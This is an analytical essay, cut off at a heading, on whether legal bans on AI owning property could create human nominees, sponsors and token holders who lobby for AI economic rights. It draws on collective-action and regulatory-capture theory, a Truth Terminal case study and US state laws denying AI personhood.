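# Human beneficiaries of AI-controlled wealth as a political lobby for AI economic rights

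## How a limit on AI ownership could create people who want it lifted

An AI system cannot own a house, sign a contract or bring a lawsuit because it is not a legal person. *Legal personhood*, the status of being able to hold legal rights and duties, belongs to humans and to bodies such as corporations. But an AI system can pick trades, pay for servers and spend from a cryptocurrency wallet while a human or a company holds legal title to the assets. *AI-controlled wealth* is assets whose use an AI system mainly decides, whoever holds legal title to them. *AI economic rights* would be the legal power of an AI system, or of an entity it runs, to own property, make contracts and sue.

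An *ownership limit* is a rule that bars a class of persons or things from holding some or all kinds of property. Lawmakers have imposed such limits on married women, foreigners and corporations, and some US states have passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood. Supporters of limits on AI want humans to keep economic power. Opponents expect more trade and investment if AI systems can own things, and some think AI systems may turn out to have interests that deserve protection.

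A limit on AI ownership might, over some years, create a lobby that gets it repealed. If AI systems can earn money but cannot own it, humans have to hold the money for them. Those people may profit from the arrangement and come to care a great deal about the law.

### The claim in five steps

Each step in this argument needs its own evidence.

1. *Lawmakers impose a limit.* The evidence would be a statute, a court ruling or a regulator's order that stops an AI system from holding something it would otherwise hold. A law against something that no AI system was about to do gives nobody a stake.
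2. *People step in between the AI and its assets.* Contracts, trust deeds and company records could show this. They would also have to show that the limit is the reason, since a developer may own its software's earnings simply because it built the software.
3. *These people profit.* Here one would want fees and token prices, and an estimate of what they would be without the limit. The part of a fee that an adviser or title-holder earns only because the limit makes the service necessary is the *intermediary's rent*.
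4. *They organise.* People with a shared stake in a rule are a *constituency*, organised or not. They become a *lobby* when they organise and spend money or effort to change the rule. Lobbying registrations, campaign donations and drafts of bills would count as evidence, provided they lead back to people with the stake.
5. *Lawmakers relax the limit.* A *relaxation* is any weakening: repeal, an exception, a new legal form, or a decision not to enforce. The evidence has to show that the lobby made a difference, and this is the hardest thing to show, because states also loosen their rules to attract fees and firms from one another.

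The sequence fails if any step fails. If each step had a four-in-five chance of following from the one before, all five would happen about a third of the time. People who profit also may not lobby to relax the limit. If they make money because of it, they may want to keep it.

### Nominees, sponsors and token holders

A *nominee* holds legal title for someone or something else. For example, a lawyer might open a brokerage account in her own name and place whatever trades an AI trading agent selects. She can charge for this because the agent cannot open the account itself.

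A *sponsor* funds an AI agent or is responsible for its debts and conduct. For example, a software firm is a sponsor if it pays for an agent's computing and guarantees its server lease. If the agent runs up a bill it cannot pay, the firm must pay it.

A *token holder* owns a tradable crypto token whose price or income depends on an AI agent. For example, someone might buy 1% of the tokens tied to an agent that sells music. She has no duties toward the agent and may know nothing about how it works, but she loses money if a court rules the arrangement void.

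A person can be more than one kind of beneficiary, and an AI system can have several kinds, as Truth Terminal does with its foundation and its token holders.

### Why some groups lobby and others do not

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act together to further it, even when all of them are rational and would gain. Economists and political scientists had often assumed that they would. A favourable law is a collective good because everyone in the group benefits from it, including those who did nothing to bring it about. Each member therefore has a reason to let the others do the work.

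Olson put this as an inequality. Let V be the new law's value to the whole group, C the total cost of getting it passed, and F the fraction of V that goes to one member. That member will pay for the whole campaign if F × V > C. If the members share the gain equally, V must be more than five times C in a group of five, and more than a million times C in a group of a million.

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member passes this test, and such a group will probably get what it wants. An "intermediate" group has no such member but is small enough for people to notice who is shirking, and it may or may not act. In a "latent" group no single contribution is noticeable, so nobody contributes unless the organisers can offer a selective incentive, a reward or punishment that depends on whether a person joins. American farmers joined the Farm Bureau in its early years partly because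 members had first call on a government-funded adviser. Organising also costs more as numbers grow. Inequality among members makes action more likely, because a member with a very large share of the benefit may pay for everything while the small ones ride free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

Most of Olson's evidence on business lobbies is descriptive. Of 421 American trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Particular industries kept winning tariffs and tax loopholes, while business as a whole, a large latent group, failed to stop social-welfare laws and progressive taxation. For AI, the backers of one agent might be like an industry, and everyone who might someday profit from AI economic rights would be like business as a whole.

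Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that organised groups want regulation itself from the state, and that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" for its own benefit. An industry has to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer, so control over who may enter is worth more to it. The opposition stays quiet for a reason close to Olson's. When a policy harms each outsider only slightly, finding out about it and fighting it is not worth the effort.

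Stigler tested this on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. The limits were looser in states where farmers had more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (so trucks threatened the railroads less) and where the roads were better. Together, these three measures accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks across 48 states. But one of them, road quality, is a public-interest measure, which Stigler included because the public would worry about damage to highways. His second test, on occupational licensing, gave weaker results, with more than half of the coefficients not statistically significant.

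People now know the article mainly for the idea of "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in it. A critic in ProMarket complained that he "overclaims", citing mainly the "as a rule" sentence. The introduction to ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) is more favorable and finds the evidence of political distortion overwhelming, but still holds that regulation is worse than the problem it is meant to fix only in some cases. That seems about right for AI ownership. Stigler gives a reason to ask who would gain from a given rule, but his results are too uneven to predict that those who gain will write it.

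People who deal in a forbidden thing may support the ban, although Olson's and Stigler's accounts might lead one to expect them to fight it. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) gives the standard example. Baptists supported laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because they shut down legal competitors for the day. Yandle came to this view as a government economist reviewing proposed regulations. He had expected firms to welcome his attempts to remove costly rules, but found that some feared he would succeed.

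Yandle thought such coalitions did best when the Baptists had a real public concern to address. He also listed the shocks that can break one up: new technology, population shifts, changes in the cost of labour or materials, and new information about who pays. He argued that AT&T's telephone monopoly weakened once microwave and satellite links opened markets worth more to the company than its protected one. These explanations came after the event, and Yandle himself described the theory as "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. Still, it shows that people can make a living from a ban without wanting it lifted.

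Gordon Tullock's *transitional gains trap*, which he described in 1975, explains why a rule can survive when hardly anyone still profits from it. *Transitional gains and rent extraction* (Holcombe, 2019) summarises the idea. The value of all the future rents goes into the price of whatever asset a person must own to collect them, so the first owner takes the gain. Later owners pay full price and earn only a normal return, but they would lose heavily if the rule were repealed.

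Tullock's main illustration was taxi permits, according to the Independent Institute's *Freedom, Fairness, and the Transitional Gains Trap*. New York requires cab owners to have a permit called a medallion and limits the number available. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, reported that the price of a medallion rose by over 2,700 percent between 1975 and 2013, and that one sold for $1.26 million. Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, concluded that the city could no longer deregulate because doing so would wipe out the savings of drivers who had bought medallions. Phasing the system out would not help much, since nobody wants to buy an asset that is certain to fall in value. Dublin partly avoided the problem by giving the new licences to existing operators, who could sell them to newcomers.

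### An invented example

All the numbers in what follows are invented.

Suppose an AI agent earns $1,000,000 a year, but the law forbids it to own anything. A nominee holds its accounts and keeps 10%, or $100,000. Each year there is a 20% chance that a regulator discovers the arrangement and fines the nominee $200,000, an expected cost of $40,000, so the nominee nets $60,000 on average. If lawmakers repeal the ban, the agent can hold its own accounts and needs only an administrator for the paperwork. Many firms can do that work, so competition lowers the fee to 1%, or $10,000. Repeal would therefore cost the nominee $50,000 a year even if it won the new contract, so it would probably defend the ban, as the bootleggers did.

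Enforcement can change this. The nominee does better under the ban as long as its expected fine is below $90,000, which means a yearly chance of a fine below 45%. Above that, it would do better under repeal. It would do best if the state licensed a few nominees, dropped the fines and kept the ban on AI ownership, because it would then keep the whole $100,000. This is Stigler's control over entry, and it matters for the five-step argument because licensing nominees also relaxes the limit. The same firm could sensibly lobby for the licence and against repeal.

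Suppose the nominee now sells its business. At an interest rate of 5%, an extra $50,000 a year is worth $1 million, so the buyer pays that much for it and the seller keeps the gain. The buyer earns only an ordinary return on the money but would lose the $1 million if the ban were repealed, so it has a reason to defend the ban without ever having profited from it. This depends on the nominee having something scarce to sell, such as a licence or a reputation among banks. If anyone could set up as a nominee, competition would push down the 10% fee and leave little rent to protect.

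A hundred people hold tokens in the agent. Their claims would be worth $10 million in total if the law securely recognised them, but buyers discount them by 30% for legal risk, so they trade at $7 million. Repealing the limit removes the discount and raises the value of the claims by $3 million, or an average of $30,000 per holder.

Whether the token holders organise may depend more on how the tokens are distributed than on how many holders there are. With equal holdings, F is 0.01 and V is $3 million, so repeal is worth $30,000 to each holder. If a campaign costs $20,000, any one of them would gain by paying for it alone. If it costs $500,000, none would, and at least 17 would have to share the cost. That makes them an intermediate group at best, and perhaps not even that, since people who hold tokens through anonymous wallets cannot easily see who isn't contributing. But if one investor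 owns 40% of the tokens, repeal is worth $1.2 million to that investor, who could pay the full $500,000 and still gain $700,000.

Stigler thought that the smallest industries stay out of politics unless they have some special advantage, such as being concentrated in a thinly populated district, so he would have expected a group this small to struggle. A hundred token holders would have almost no influence on a national legislature, though they might have some in a small state that wants their business. Holders of many agents' tokens could pool their efforts, but as the pool grows, each member gets a smaller share of the gain and so has less reason to contribute, as Olson argued.

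A million other people lose $5 each from the repeal, say because the agent can now leave debts that no human has to pay. Together they lose $5 million, more than the $3 million the holders gain. None of them will read a bill to save $5, so on these figures the repeal could pass although it does more harm than good. If each of the million gained $5 instead, perhaps from cheaper services, the repeal would do more good than harm, but the token holders would run the same campaign for the same reason. The existence of a lobby therefore shows that some people have a stake in a rule, but not whether the change they want is a good one.

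Tullock's trap can also protect a repeal that has already happened, which may make the ban harder to restore than it was to lift. People who buy tokens after the repeal pay the full $10 million. If lawmakers then want to bring the ban back, those buyers stand to lose $3 million that they paid in good faith, and they will resist for the same reason taxi owners do.

The sponsor has a different worry, which is liability for the agent's debts. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance each year of running up $2 million in debts that it cannot pay. The sponsor is liable for these debts, at an expected cost of $100,000 a year. It wants a legal form in which the agent's creditors can take the agent's assets but cannot pursue the sponsor. AI ownership does not by itself provide this protection, since lawmakers could let AI systems own property and still hold sponsors liable. Lawmakers could also give the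 sponsor all it wanted while keeping the ban, by letting it put the agent's business into a company with limited liability. Token holders might object to that, because lenders who have lost their guarantor will charge the agent more.

So the beneficiaries of AI-controlled wealth may want different things. Here the nominee opposes repeal, the token holders favour it, and the sponsor is indifferent unless it comes with a shield. Under the inequality, the nominee also has the advantage of being a group of one (F = 1), so it can start spending without anyone's agreement. The holders have $3 million at stake against the nominee's $1 million, but may still be slower to move. Either side can look for Baptists to support. The nominee can support people who fear what AI systems would do with wealth, and the token holders can support people who believe that AI systems deserve rights or that trading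 with them would make everyone richer.

### Who has argued this before

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this argument. It describes a future in which humans gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace them, without any sudden seizure of power. The possible remedies it lists include restrictions on "AI ownership of assets or participation in markets", but it does not expect them to last. Such limits give up some of the value that AI could produce, and the more value they give up, the stronger the incentive to get round them. A country that accepts the loss may also fall behind countries that do not. The paper concludes that limits on AI influence will mostly be stopgaps, though perhaps useful ones while people look for something better.

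Kulveit and colleagues also describe how wealth turns into political influence. Companies lobby and donate, and politicians look after the firms that their voters' prosperity depends on even when nobody lobbies them. Their historical example is the tobacco industry, which spent money to influence both policy and public attitudes. Firms that replace workers with AI would have a reason to push for rules that favour the replacement, and success would give them more money to spend on influence. People and institutions following their own incentives would be enough to produce this, without any plan by an AI system. Kulveit and colleagues observe that companies building AI already have a reason to resist some regulation for the sake of future profits.

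The paper by Kulveit and colleagues covers the limit, the pressure against it and the route from money to policy. It illustrates its argument with historical examples but does not measure how strong the pressure is. The human actors it discusses are mostly companies, officials, consumers and citizens, and it does not mention nominees, sponsors or token holders. Pressure to evade a limit also may not become pressure to repeal it. A firm that can evade a rule cheaply has little reason to pay for a campaign against it, and the nominee in the example makes its living from evasion. The pressure the paper describes could leave a limit in law for decades with hardly anyone obeying it.

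Their forecast also assumes that AI systems will keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios with *Gradual Disempowerment* as one of its two main targets, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption such accounts share. The pressure on ownership limits also depends on this progress. If AI agents stopped getting better at earning money, improvements in their earning ability would no longer raise the cost of forbidding them to own it.

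People on online forums have debated whether "digital minds", a term that covers AI systems and emulations of human brains, should do the lobbying themselves. One proponent of giving them market rights without votes compares them with corporations, which cannot vote but may lobby. The proponent concedes that this could produce more coalitions seeking special favours at everyone else's expense, and suggests that the law could refuse to register digital minds as lobbyists. Such a rule would not restrict human token holders, who can already lobby.

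No one appears to have made the whole argument that a limit on AI ownership would create human beneficiaries who form a lobby and get the limit repealed. Nor does anyone in these debates seem to have considered nominees, who profit from AI-controlled wealth and would pay to keep the limit.

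## Truth Terminal: a foundation and token holders around one AI's money

Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, built Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on the social network X. It became famous in late 2024 for owning, in a loose sense, millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Ayrey and a foundation look after its money, and tens of thousands of people have bought a token whose price rises and falls with the attention the chatbot's posts get. Truth Terminal therefore has a nominee, a sponsor and token holders, any of whom might want the law on AI ownership to change.

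### How a chatbot came to have a wallet

Ayrey started with an experiment called Infinite Backrooms, in which two copies of the AI model Claude talked to each other with no human taking part. MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* recounts that they came upon Goatse, an obscene image from early internet forums, and wrote a mock religion around it. Ayrey then trained an open-source Llama model on his own conversations with Claude. He wanted a copy of himself, but according to Pirate Wires, a mistake in his code filled most of the training data with exchanges in which Claude had refused to do something. The new model talked like a crude teenage version of him, and he gave it an X account. Vasileva's *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* describes the early project as art.

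The bot had a few dozen followers until Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, began chatting with it in the summer of 2024. That July he gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. MDZ reports that the bot first gave him a made-up address, where any money he sent would have been lost for good. Ayrey created a real wallet and corrected the post. The first payment from the gift was $1,000 to Ayrey, for access to an image generator.

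In October an anonymous stranger created Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, on pump.fun, a website where anyone can make a token. GOAT is a memecoin, a cryptocurrency named after an internet joke, and its price depends mostly on how much attention it gets. The academic paper *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) says the stranger took the idea from the bot's posts and the bot endorsed the coin soon afterwards. The Information reports that Ayrey did not prompt the endorsement. Within about ten days, all the GOAT in existence was worth over $500 million. Andreessen has denied owning GOAT or having any connection with it, according to Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024).

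On 12 October the bot posted a wallet address, and people began sending it tokens. Most senders probably wanted publicity. Blockworks called the gifts "cheap advertising", since a token the bot mentioned could jump in price. BlockBeats' *What does Truth Terminal's wallet contain* (2024) compares them with an earlier fashion for animal-themed coins, whose makers sent tokens to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, so they could advertise the connection. The makers of PlanetAI sent the bot nearly 80% of the token's supply.

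### What the holdings were worth

Reports of Truth Terminal's wealth differ by a factor of a hundred, partly because prices moved quickly and partly because the reports count different things. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, published one of the figures.

| Date | Reported value | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | about $656,000 | the bot's Solana wallet, nearly all of it GOAT | Arkham |
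| 24 October 2024 | about $9.4 million | $1.4 million of GOAT and $8 million of other tokens | Unchained |
| 25 October 2024 | over $20 million | the same wallet, including $10.8 million of a token labelled "fake" GOAT | BlockBeats |
| January 2025 | $43 million | a portfolio of more than 500 donated tokens | Vasileva |
| No date given | $66 million | money the bot "earned", with no method given | MDZ |

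The two late October figures seem to differ mostly because BlockBeats counted the "fake" GOAT, an imitation of the real token, and Unchained apparently did not.

This kind of valuation multiplies the number of tokens by the latest price, which is unreliable when one holder owns most of a token. The PlanetAI in the wallet had a paper value of $5.8 million, but hardly anyone was trading it, so selling even a small part would probably have made the price collapse. The January figure of $43 million has the same problem. Vasileva values one donated token, BORI, at over $25 million, more than half of the portfolio, and says that selling the donations would have meant "essentially killing the projects", so nobody could have spent the full amount. I put even less weight on the $66 million figure, which comes with no date or method.

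GOAT peaked at about $1.35 on 17 November 2024. By August 2026 it had fallen 99%, to about 1.4 cents, and all the GOAT in existence was worth $14.1 million, according to CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus*. Vasileva reported in January 2025 that the bot held around 0.5% of the supply, or 5 million tokens. Those tokens would have been worth nearly $7 million at the peak and about $70,000 in August 2026. The bot may hold more than 5 million, since its keepers planned to buy more. The rest of the portfolio is harder to value because much of it was in tokens that had few buyers even at the height of the craze.

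### The foundation

Anyone with a cryptocurrency wallet's private key, a secret number that authorises payments, can move its tokens, even if someone else legally owns them. In the autumn of 2024 Ayrey had the key. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, he wrote that he managed the wallet himself, would transfer it to "a legal entity (trust or similar)", and would leave the holdings alone until there was a transparent way of making decisions.

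He also had a tax problem. The bot could not legally own the tokens, so a tax authority might have treated them as his, and tax on tens of millions of dollars of unsellable tokens could have ruined him. Vasileva reports that lawyers looked for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving him with a huge tax bill based on their paper value.

In January 2025 Ayrey announced that a foundation would manage Truth Terminal's wallet and intellectual property, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025). A foundation is a legal entity without shareholders, whose managers use its assets for a stated purpose. This one is supposed to protect the bot from outside interference and pay for its legal and technical support. Ayrey presented it as a short-term solution until Truth Terminal could become an autonomous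 entity.

In ChainCatcher's account, Ayrey did not say what would count as autonomous. If the AI must own property itself, the foundation has to wait for the law to change. But he might be satisfied with a company whose directors promise to carry out whatever the model decides, which he could set up under existing law. The account also leaves out which country's law governs the foundation, who has the wallet key now, and who sits on the "financial committee" that discusses the assets with Ayrey. The plan was for a permanent council to take over later.

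The arrangement resembles a trust for a child, and Ayrey has compared the bot to a child. But unlike a child's trustees, the foundation's managers have no fixed date by which they must hand over the money, and they may be able to decide for themselves whether the bot is ready.

### The Fartcoin sale

The foundation's first big decision was to sell most of the bot's Fartcoin, another donated memecoin. The holding had grown from about $40,000 to $25 million, as CoinGape's *Truth Terminal’s Fartcoin Soars 62,400%, Hits $25M Holdings* reported, and the bot had become the largest holder. Selling on the open market would have pushed the price down, so in early January 2025 the committee and Ayrey discussed how to avoid that. They accepted an anonymous buyer's offer and completed a private sale on 21 January, on the condition that the buyer not resell in a way that would move the market. Jakobson's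 *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* reported that Ayrey described this condition as the tokens being "held responsibly".

Vasileva puts the sale at 15 million tokens, which left the bot with about $7.4 million worth. Amaral (2025), in *FARTCOIN Price Plummets as Terminal of Truths Dumps $25 Million*, values the sale at $25 million, or about $1.67 per token. That is roughly the market price before Fartcoin fell 13% on the news, so the $25 million may be the tokens' market value, and the buyer may well have paid less in return for accepting limits on resale.

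Ayrey said part of the proceeds had gone into more GOAT, which the foundation planned to hold long term. He also said the foundation could now afford to hire a team, give grants and buy equipment such as GPUs, the chips that run AI models. The sale matters more for the lobbying question than the headline valuations do, because it produced money the foundation could use to pay people.

### What the bot decides and what its keepers decide

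It is doubtful whether the bot makes enough of the decisions for its money to count as AI-controlled wealth. The committee and Ayrey chose to sell the Fartcoin and agreed the terms. BlockBeats found only one swap in the wallet up to late October 2024, an exchange of 500 million "fake" GOAT for 1.86 million real GOAT, which supplied nearly all the real GOAT in the wallet. BlockBeats suspected that whoever controlled the wallet had close ties to the fake token, but did not show this. It also found two small purchases of new memecoins, but no evidence of who had picked them. The payment for the image generator may be the closest to a decision by the bot, but it went to Ayrey, who also ran the wallet.

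The bot has had more influence over other people's money than over its own. On 23 October 2024 it posted, "I have no personal autonomy, because I have no wallet." Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, offered to help set up a wallet that the bot would control. The bot replied by asking what species Russell was. Traders guessed that Russell was Armstrong's dog and bought a token called RUSSELL, and its price rose.

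Even Truth Terminal's posts may not be entirely its own. Ayrey has said that the bot wrote all of them. But in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he told Agnew, "I select branches on this", meaning that the model produces several continuations and he follows the ones he finds interesting. Both statements can be true if the model wrote every word and Ayrey chose which continuations to keep. It would be useful to know how often he did this, and whether he did it for the posts that moved prices.

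Sceptics think the whole affair is a show. Blockworks called it "AI theater" that could make its audience rich if the bot happened to mention the right tokens. The Daily Dot mocked the claim that the bot was becoming a millionaire on its own, and pointed out that the money came from donations by memecoin traders. BlockBeats wrote that real people were behind everything the bot did. Kelly Ye, a fund manager with money in GOAT, praised the bot to Unchained for providing constant marketing and removing the need to pay promoters, a point that a sceptic could also make.

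I think the sceptics are mostly right about the money, though the bot's posts moved markets and Ayrey seems to take the project seriously. If they are right, the donors were paying for attention, and it hardly matters to them that an AI system cannot legally own its wallet. Buterin received the same kind of gifts, and he can legally own property. The legal limit could even help people who promote the tokens, because it is part of their pitch.

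### Ayrey and the foundation

Ayrey would gain less than one might expect from letting AIs own property. Once the foundation has title to the tokens, it should deal with most of his tax problem without any change in the law. If the bot could own its assets directly, he might also lose his say over how to spend them.

He does have a personal stake in GOAT. He said in late 2024 that other people had given him the 1.25 million tokens he held, and that he had not traded since the hype began because he knew too much about how the bot worked. Those tokens were worth about $1.7 million at the peak and about $18,000 at the August 2026 price. CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* reported that he was likely to give his GOAT to the bot.

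Liability might give Ayrey a better reason to want a new law. The Information compared the bot's promotion of GOAT to the patter of a boiler-room stock trader. Buyers who lost money could not sue the bot, so they would probably sue Ayrey or the foundation. He might welcome a law that let them sue the bot, provided it also stopped them from suing him. That would put him in the position of the sponsor in the earlier example.

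The foundation is a nominee, so letting the AI own its money would remove the foundation's main reason to exist. ChainCatcher mentions no management fee, and the foundation has no shareholders to collect one. But anyone it employs or gives grants to would have income that depends on it. These people might sincerely support autonomy for the bot and still find reasons to delay it. If the bot owned its money, though, it might keep paying them, and they would then have little to lose.

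### Does the price of GOAT depend on the law?

A GOAT token gives its owner no share of the bot's income or of the tokens in its wallet. A stranger made it, and neither Ayrey nor the foundation owes its holders anything. Unlike the token holders in the earlier example, GOAT holders have no claims that a change in the law could make more secure. (Some platforms do sell tokens that come with a share of an agent's income, and their buyers are closer to the example.)

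The law could still affect the price by changing how people feel about the bot, but two episodes in the price history are weak evidence of this. GOAT rose to a record within a day of the bot's complaint that it had no wallet, but the bot was asking for technical control of a key, not legal ownership. Binance, a large exchange, had also launched contracts for betting on GOAT's price at about that time, which would have brought in buyers anyway. RUSSELL rose after a question about a dog, which had nothing to do with the bot's legal rights.

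GOAT also rose about 16% when Ayrey announced the foundation, which was news about the bot's legal position. But in the same announcement he said the foundation had sold Fartcoin to buy GOAT, and Fartcoin fell by about as much as GOAT rose. Traders were more likely reacting to that trade than to the bot's new legal protection, which gave them no obvious reason to sell one of its main holdings.

GOAT's price seems to depend on attention, and I can find no good evidence that it depends on the law. AI ownership might even hurt token holders. The foundation says it will keep its GOAT for the long term, whereas a bot with its own key could sell it all and move on to another meme.

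The holders would be hard to organise in any case. In October 2024, GOAT was worth $711 million and had about 40,000 holders, an average of about $18,000 each. By April 2026, CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price* listed about 75,900 holders and a total value of $18.9 million, an average of about $250 each. If AI ownership doubled the price, the average holder would gain $250, which is little reason to write to a legislator, let alone pay for a campaign. The holders are therefore close to Olson's latent group. A few large holders could have much more at stake, but they would still need a reason to think that a change in the law would raise the price.

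### Public statements and political activity

Ayrey has said publicly that he wants the bot to become autonomous, but in his interview with Agnew he talks instead about filling future models' training data with hopeful and varied material so that the models turn out better. He also warns of "a deep risk of people anthropomorphizing them and feeling like they have a soul", and complains that many people are making money from the output of "what is basically — a baby". Someone with these views could support AI ownership as a way to protect the bot from the people around it, but Ayrey does not ask for it in the interview.

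Armstrong's offer was also a public statement, and his company would have an obvious commercial interest in AI agents that make payments. Cryptocurrency firms have spent heavily on American elections, but they had their own reasons to do so before Truth Terminal became known. Finding out whether Ayrey, the foundation or large GOAT holders have lobbied, donated or testified on AI ownership would require checking lobbying registers and campaign-finance records, not news coverage of token prices.

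Armstrong's offer would not have required a new law. Software can use a private key without being a legal person, and Arkham sees this as the attraction of cryptocurrency for AI systems, since it avoids the identity checks that keep them out of banks. An agent with a key still could not sue a thief or sign a lease in its own name. But if its backers mainly want it to hold and spend tokens, it already can, so they have less reason to spend money on changing the law.

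## US state laws that deny AI legal personhood

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah already had laws in October 2024, when traders began sending tokens to the chatbot Truth Terminal, that would have stopped their courts from treating a chatbot as the owner. Tennessee passed a similar law in April 2026. All four laws limit AI's ability to own property, although several of their sponsors were more concerned with rivers, animals and human dignity than with money.

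### The four statutes

The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) was the first of these laws and came some months before the release of ChatGPT. According to the text in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023), artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" "shall not be granted personhood" in Idaho. A second sentence preserves the status of companies and other bodies that Idaho recognised before 1 July 2022. Companies founded later hardly need this protection, because the ban does not mention companies. The cutoff date might matter more if Idaho ever created a new kind of legal entity for AI systems.

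North Dakota excluded AI from legal personhood by changing a definition. Under the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023), a "person" can be an individual, an organization or a government body, but the term "does not include environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object". This is a general definition for the state's code, so a statute that gives a power to "a person" without defining the term does not give that power to an AI system.

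Utah's law has the longest list of things that cannot be legal persons. Under the Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI or ten other categories, including weather, plants and astronomical objects. The legislature defined legal personhood to include the rights and duties of "a person other than an individual", which would cover a corporation. A Utah court therefore cannot give an AI system even the limited legal status of a company.

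According to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, Tennessee's act clarifies that "person" in the state code does not include AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware or any type of machine. It became law on 28 April 2026 after votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6. The sponsors had announced a wider bill that would also have excluded machines from the terms "life" and "natural persons", according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

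The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), by Tony Rost, director of the organisation The Harder Problem, argues that such laws close the question of AI personhood permanently. None has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing new science, but "permanently" is too strong because a later legislature can repeal any of them with an ordinary bill. The laws mainly constrain judges, who might otherwise have extended personhood to an AI system case by case.

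### Companies and trusts that an AI directs

In all four states, a nominee can still hold a brokerage account for an AI trading agent. A trustee can hold title to assets and buy what an AI system recommends, though trustees normally have to use their own judgement.

An AI has more room to act through a company. *Human Indignity* (2018), a paper on AI personhood, quotes the law professor Lynn LoPucki on Shawn Bayern's argument that anyone could give an algorithm legal personhood "merely by putting it in control of a limited liability company". In Bayern's version, a person sets up the company, adopts an operating agreement that commits it to follow the algorithm's decisions, and then resigns as the only member. Lawyers disagree about whether this works, partly because many state statutes dissolve a company that goes too long without members. In a more modest version, the founder could remain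 a member and promise not to interfere.

The state laws that deny AI personhood leave open whether non-persons can run corporations, as Alexander and Caviola (2026) point out in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. If a company statute requires the manager to be a "person", the definitions in North Dakota and Tennessee may bar an AI system from formally holding that post. A human manager who does whatever the system recommends would still meet the requirement. Tennessee's sponsors cited robot chief executives as a reason for their bill, but the act does not seem to prohibit this arrangement.

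Utah even offers a legal form for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which are groups that use programs on a blockchain to make or carry out their decisions. Counsel Stack's *Legal personality* (2026) reproduces a Utah statute under which a qualifying DAO is a legal entity separate from its members and can sue in its own name. Such a DAO could own property, although an AI system within it would still own nothing.

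These laws therefore restrict AI ownership but barely affect AI-controlled wealth. An AI system could not own property in Idaho before 2022 either, which is why Alexander and Caviola expect little immediate effect. Tennessee's act leaves the business of a person who holds assets for an AI system almost unchanged.

### Ohio, Oklahoma and the other bills

Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further. Clark (2025) reported that it would declare AI systems non-sentient, deny them personhood, forbid anyone to marry one, and bar them from owning real estate and other assets. It would also make it illegal to appoint an AI system to a management or staff role at a corporation. The bill defines AI so broadly that plenty of ordinary business software might qualify. *Ohio House Bill 469*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, quotes the definition as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike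 cognitive functions", with learning and problem solving as examples.

The Ohio bill's ban on AI in management roles could give people a financial stake that the four enacted laws do not. If an AI agent made all of a company's decisions and held the title of manager, the bill would require the company to appoint a human, who could charge for signing what the agent decides. Some or all of that fee would be an intermediary's rent. The owners would want the rule repealed, but the human manager might want to keep it. The owners could also reincorporate in another state, since courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation to questions about who may run a company.

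Oklahoma came close to passing a simpler ban. Its House approved HB 3546 by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, The Regulatory Review reported. The bill reached the Senate's list for a floor vote on 21 April and died on 14 May, according to BillTrack50's *HB3546* (2026). Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said in High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) that many bills "got caught up in the Senate this year" and that he might bring some of his ideas back. He did not think that President Trump's order discouraging state AI rules applied to his bills. Nothing in his account suggests that anyone with money in AI agents stopped the bill.

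| State | What the bill would do | Latest position reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | bar AI from personhood, marriage, property and management posts | pending on 29 June 2026 | The Regulatory Review |
| Missouri | declare AI non-sentient and deny it personhood and marriage | pending on 29 June 2026 | The Regulatory Review |
| Washington and South Carolina | deny personhood to the 11 categories in Utah's law | pending on 29 June 2026 | The Regulatory Review |
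| Oklahoma | deny personhood to AI, animals, objects and environmental elements | dead on 14 May 2026 | BillTrack50 |
| Wisconsin | bar AI from marriage and all other legal rights and duties, and declare it not conscious | not among the four laws in force on 1 September 2026 | Alexander and Caviola |

The entries for 29 June may be out of date, since the same article still listed Tennessee's bill as pending two months after it became law. None of the bills in the table had become law by September.

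### Who asked for the bans

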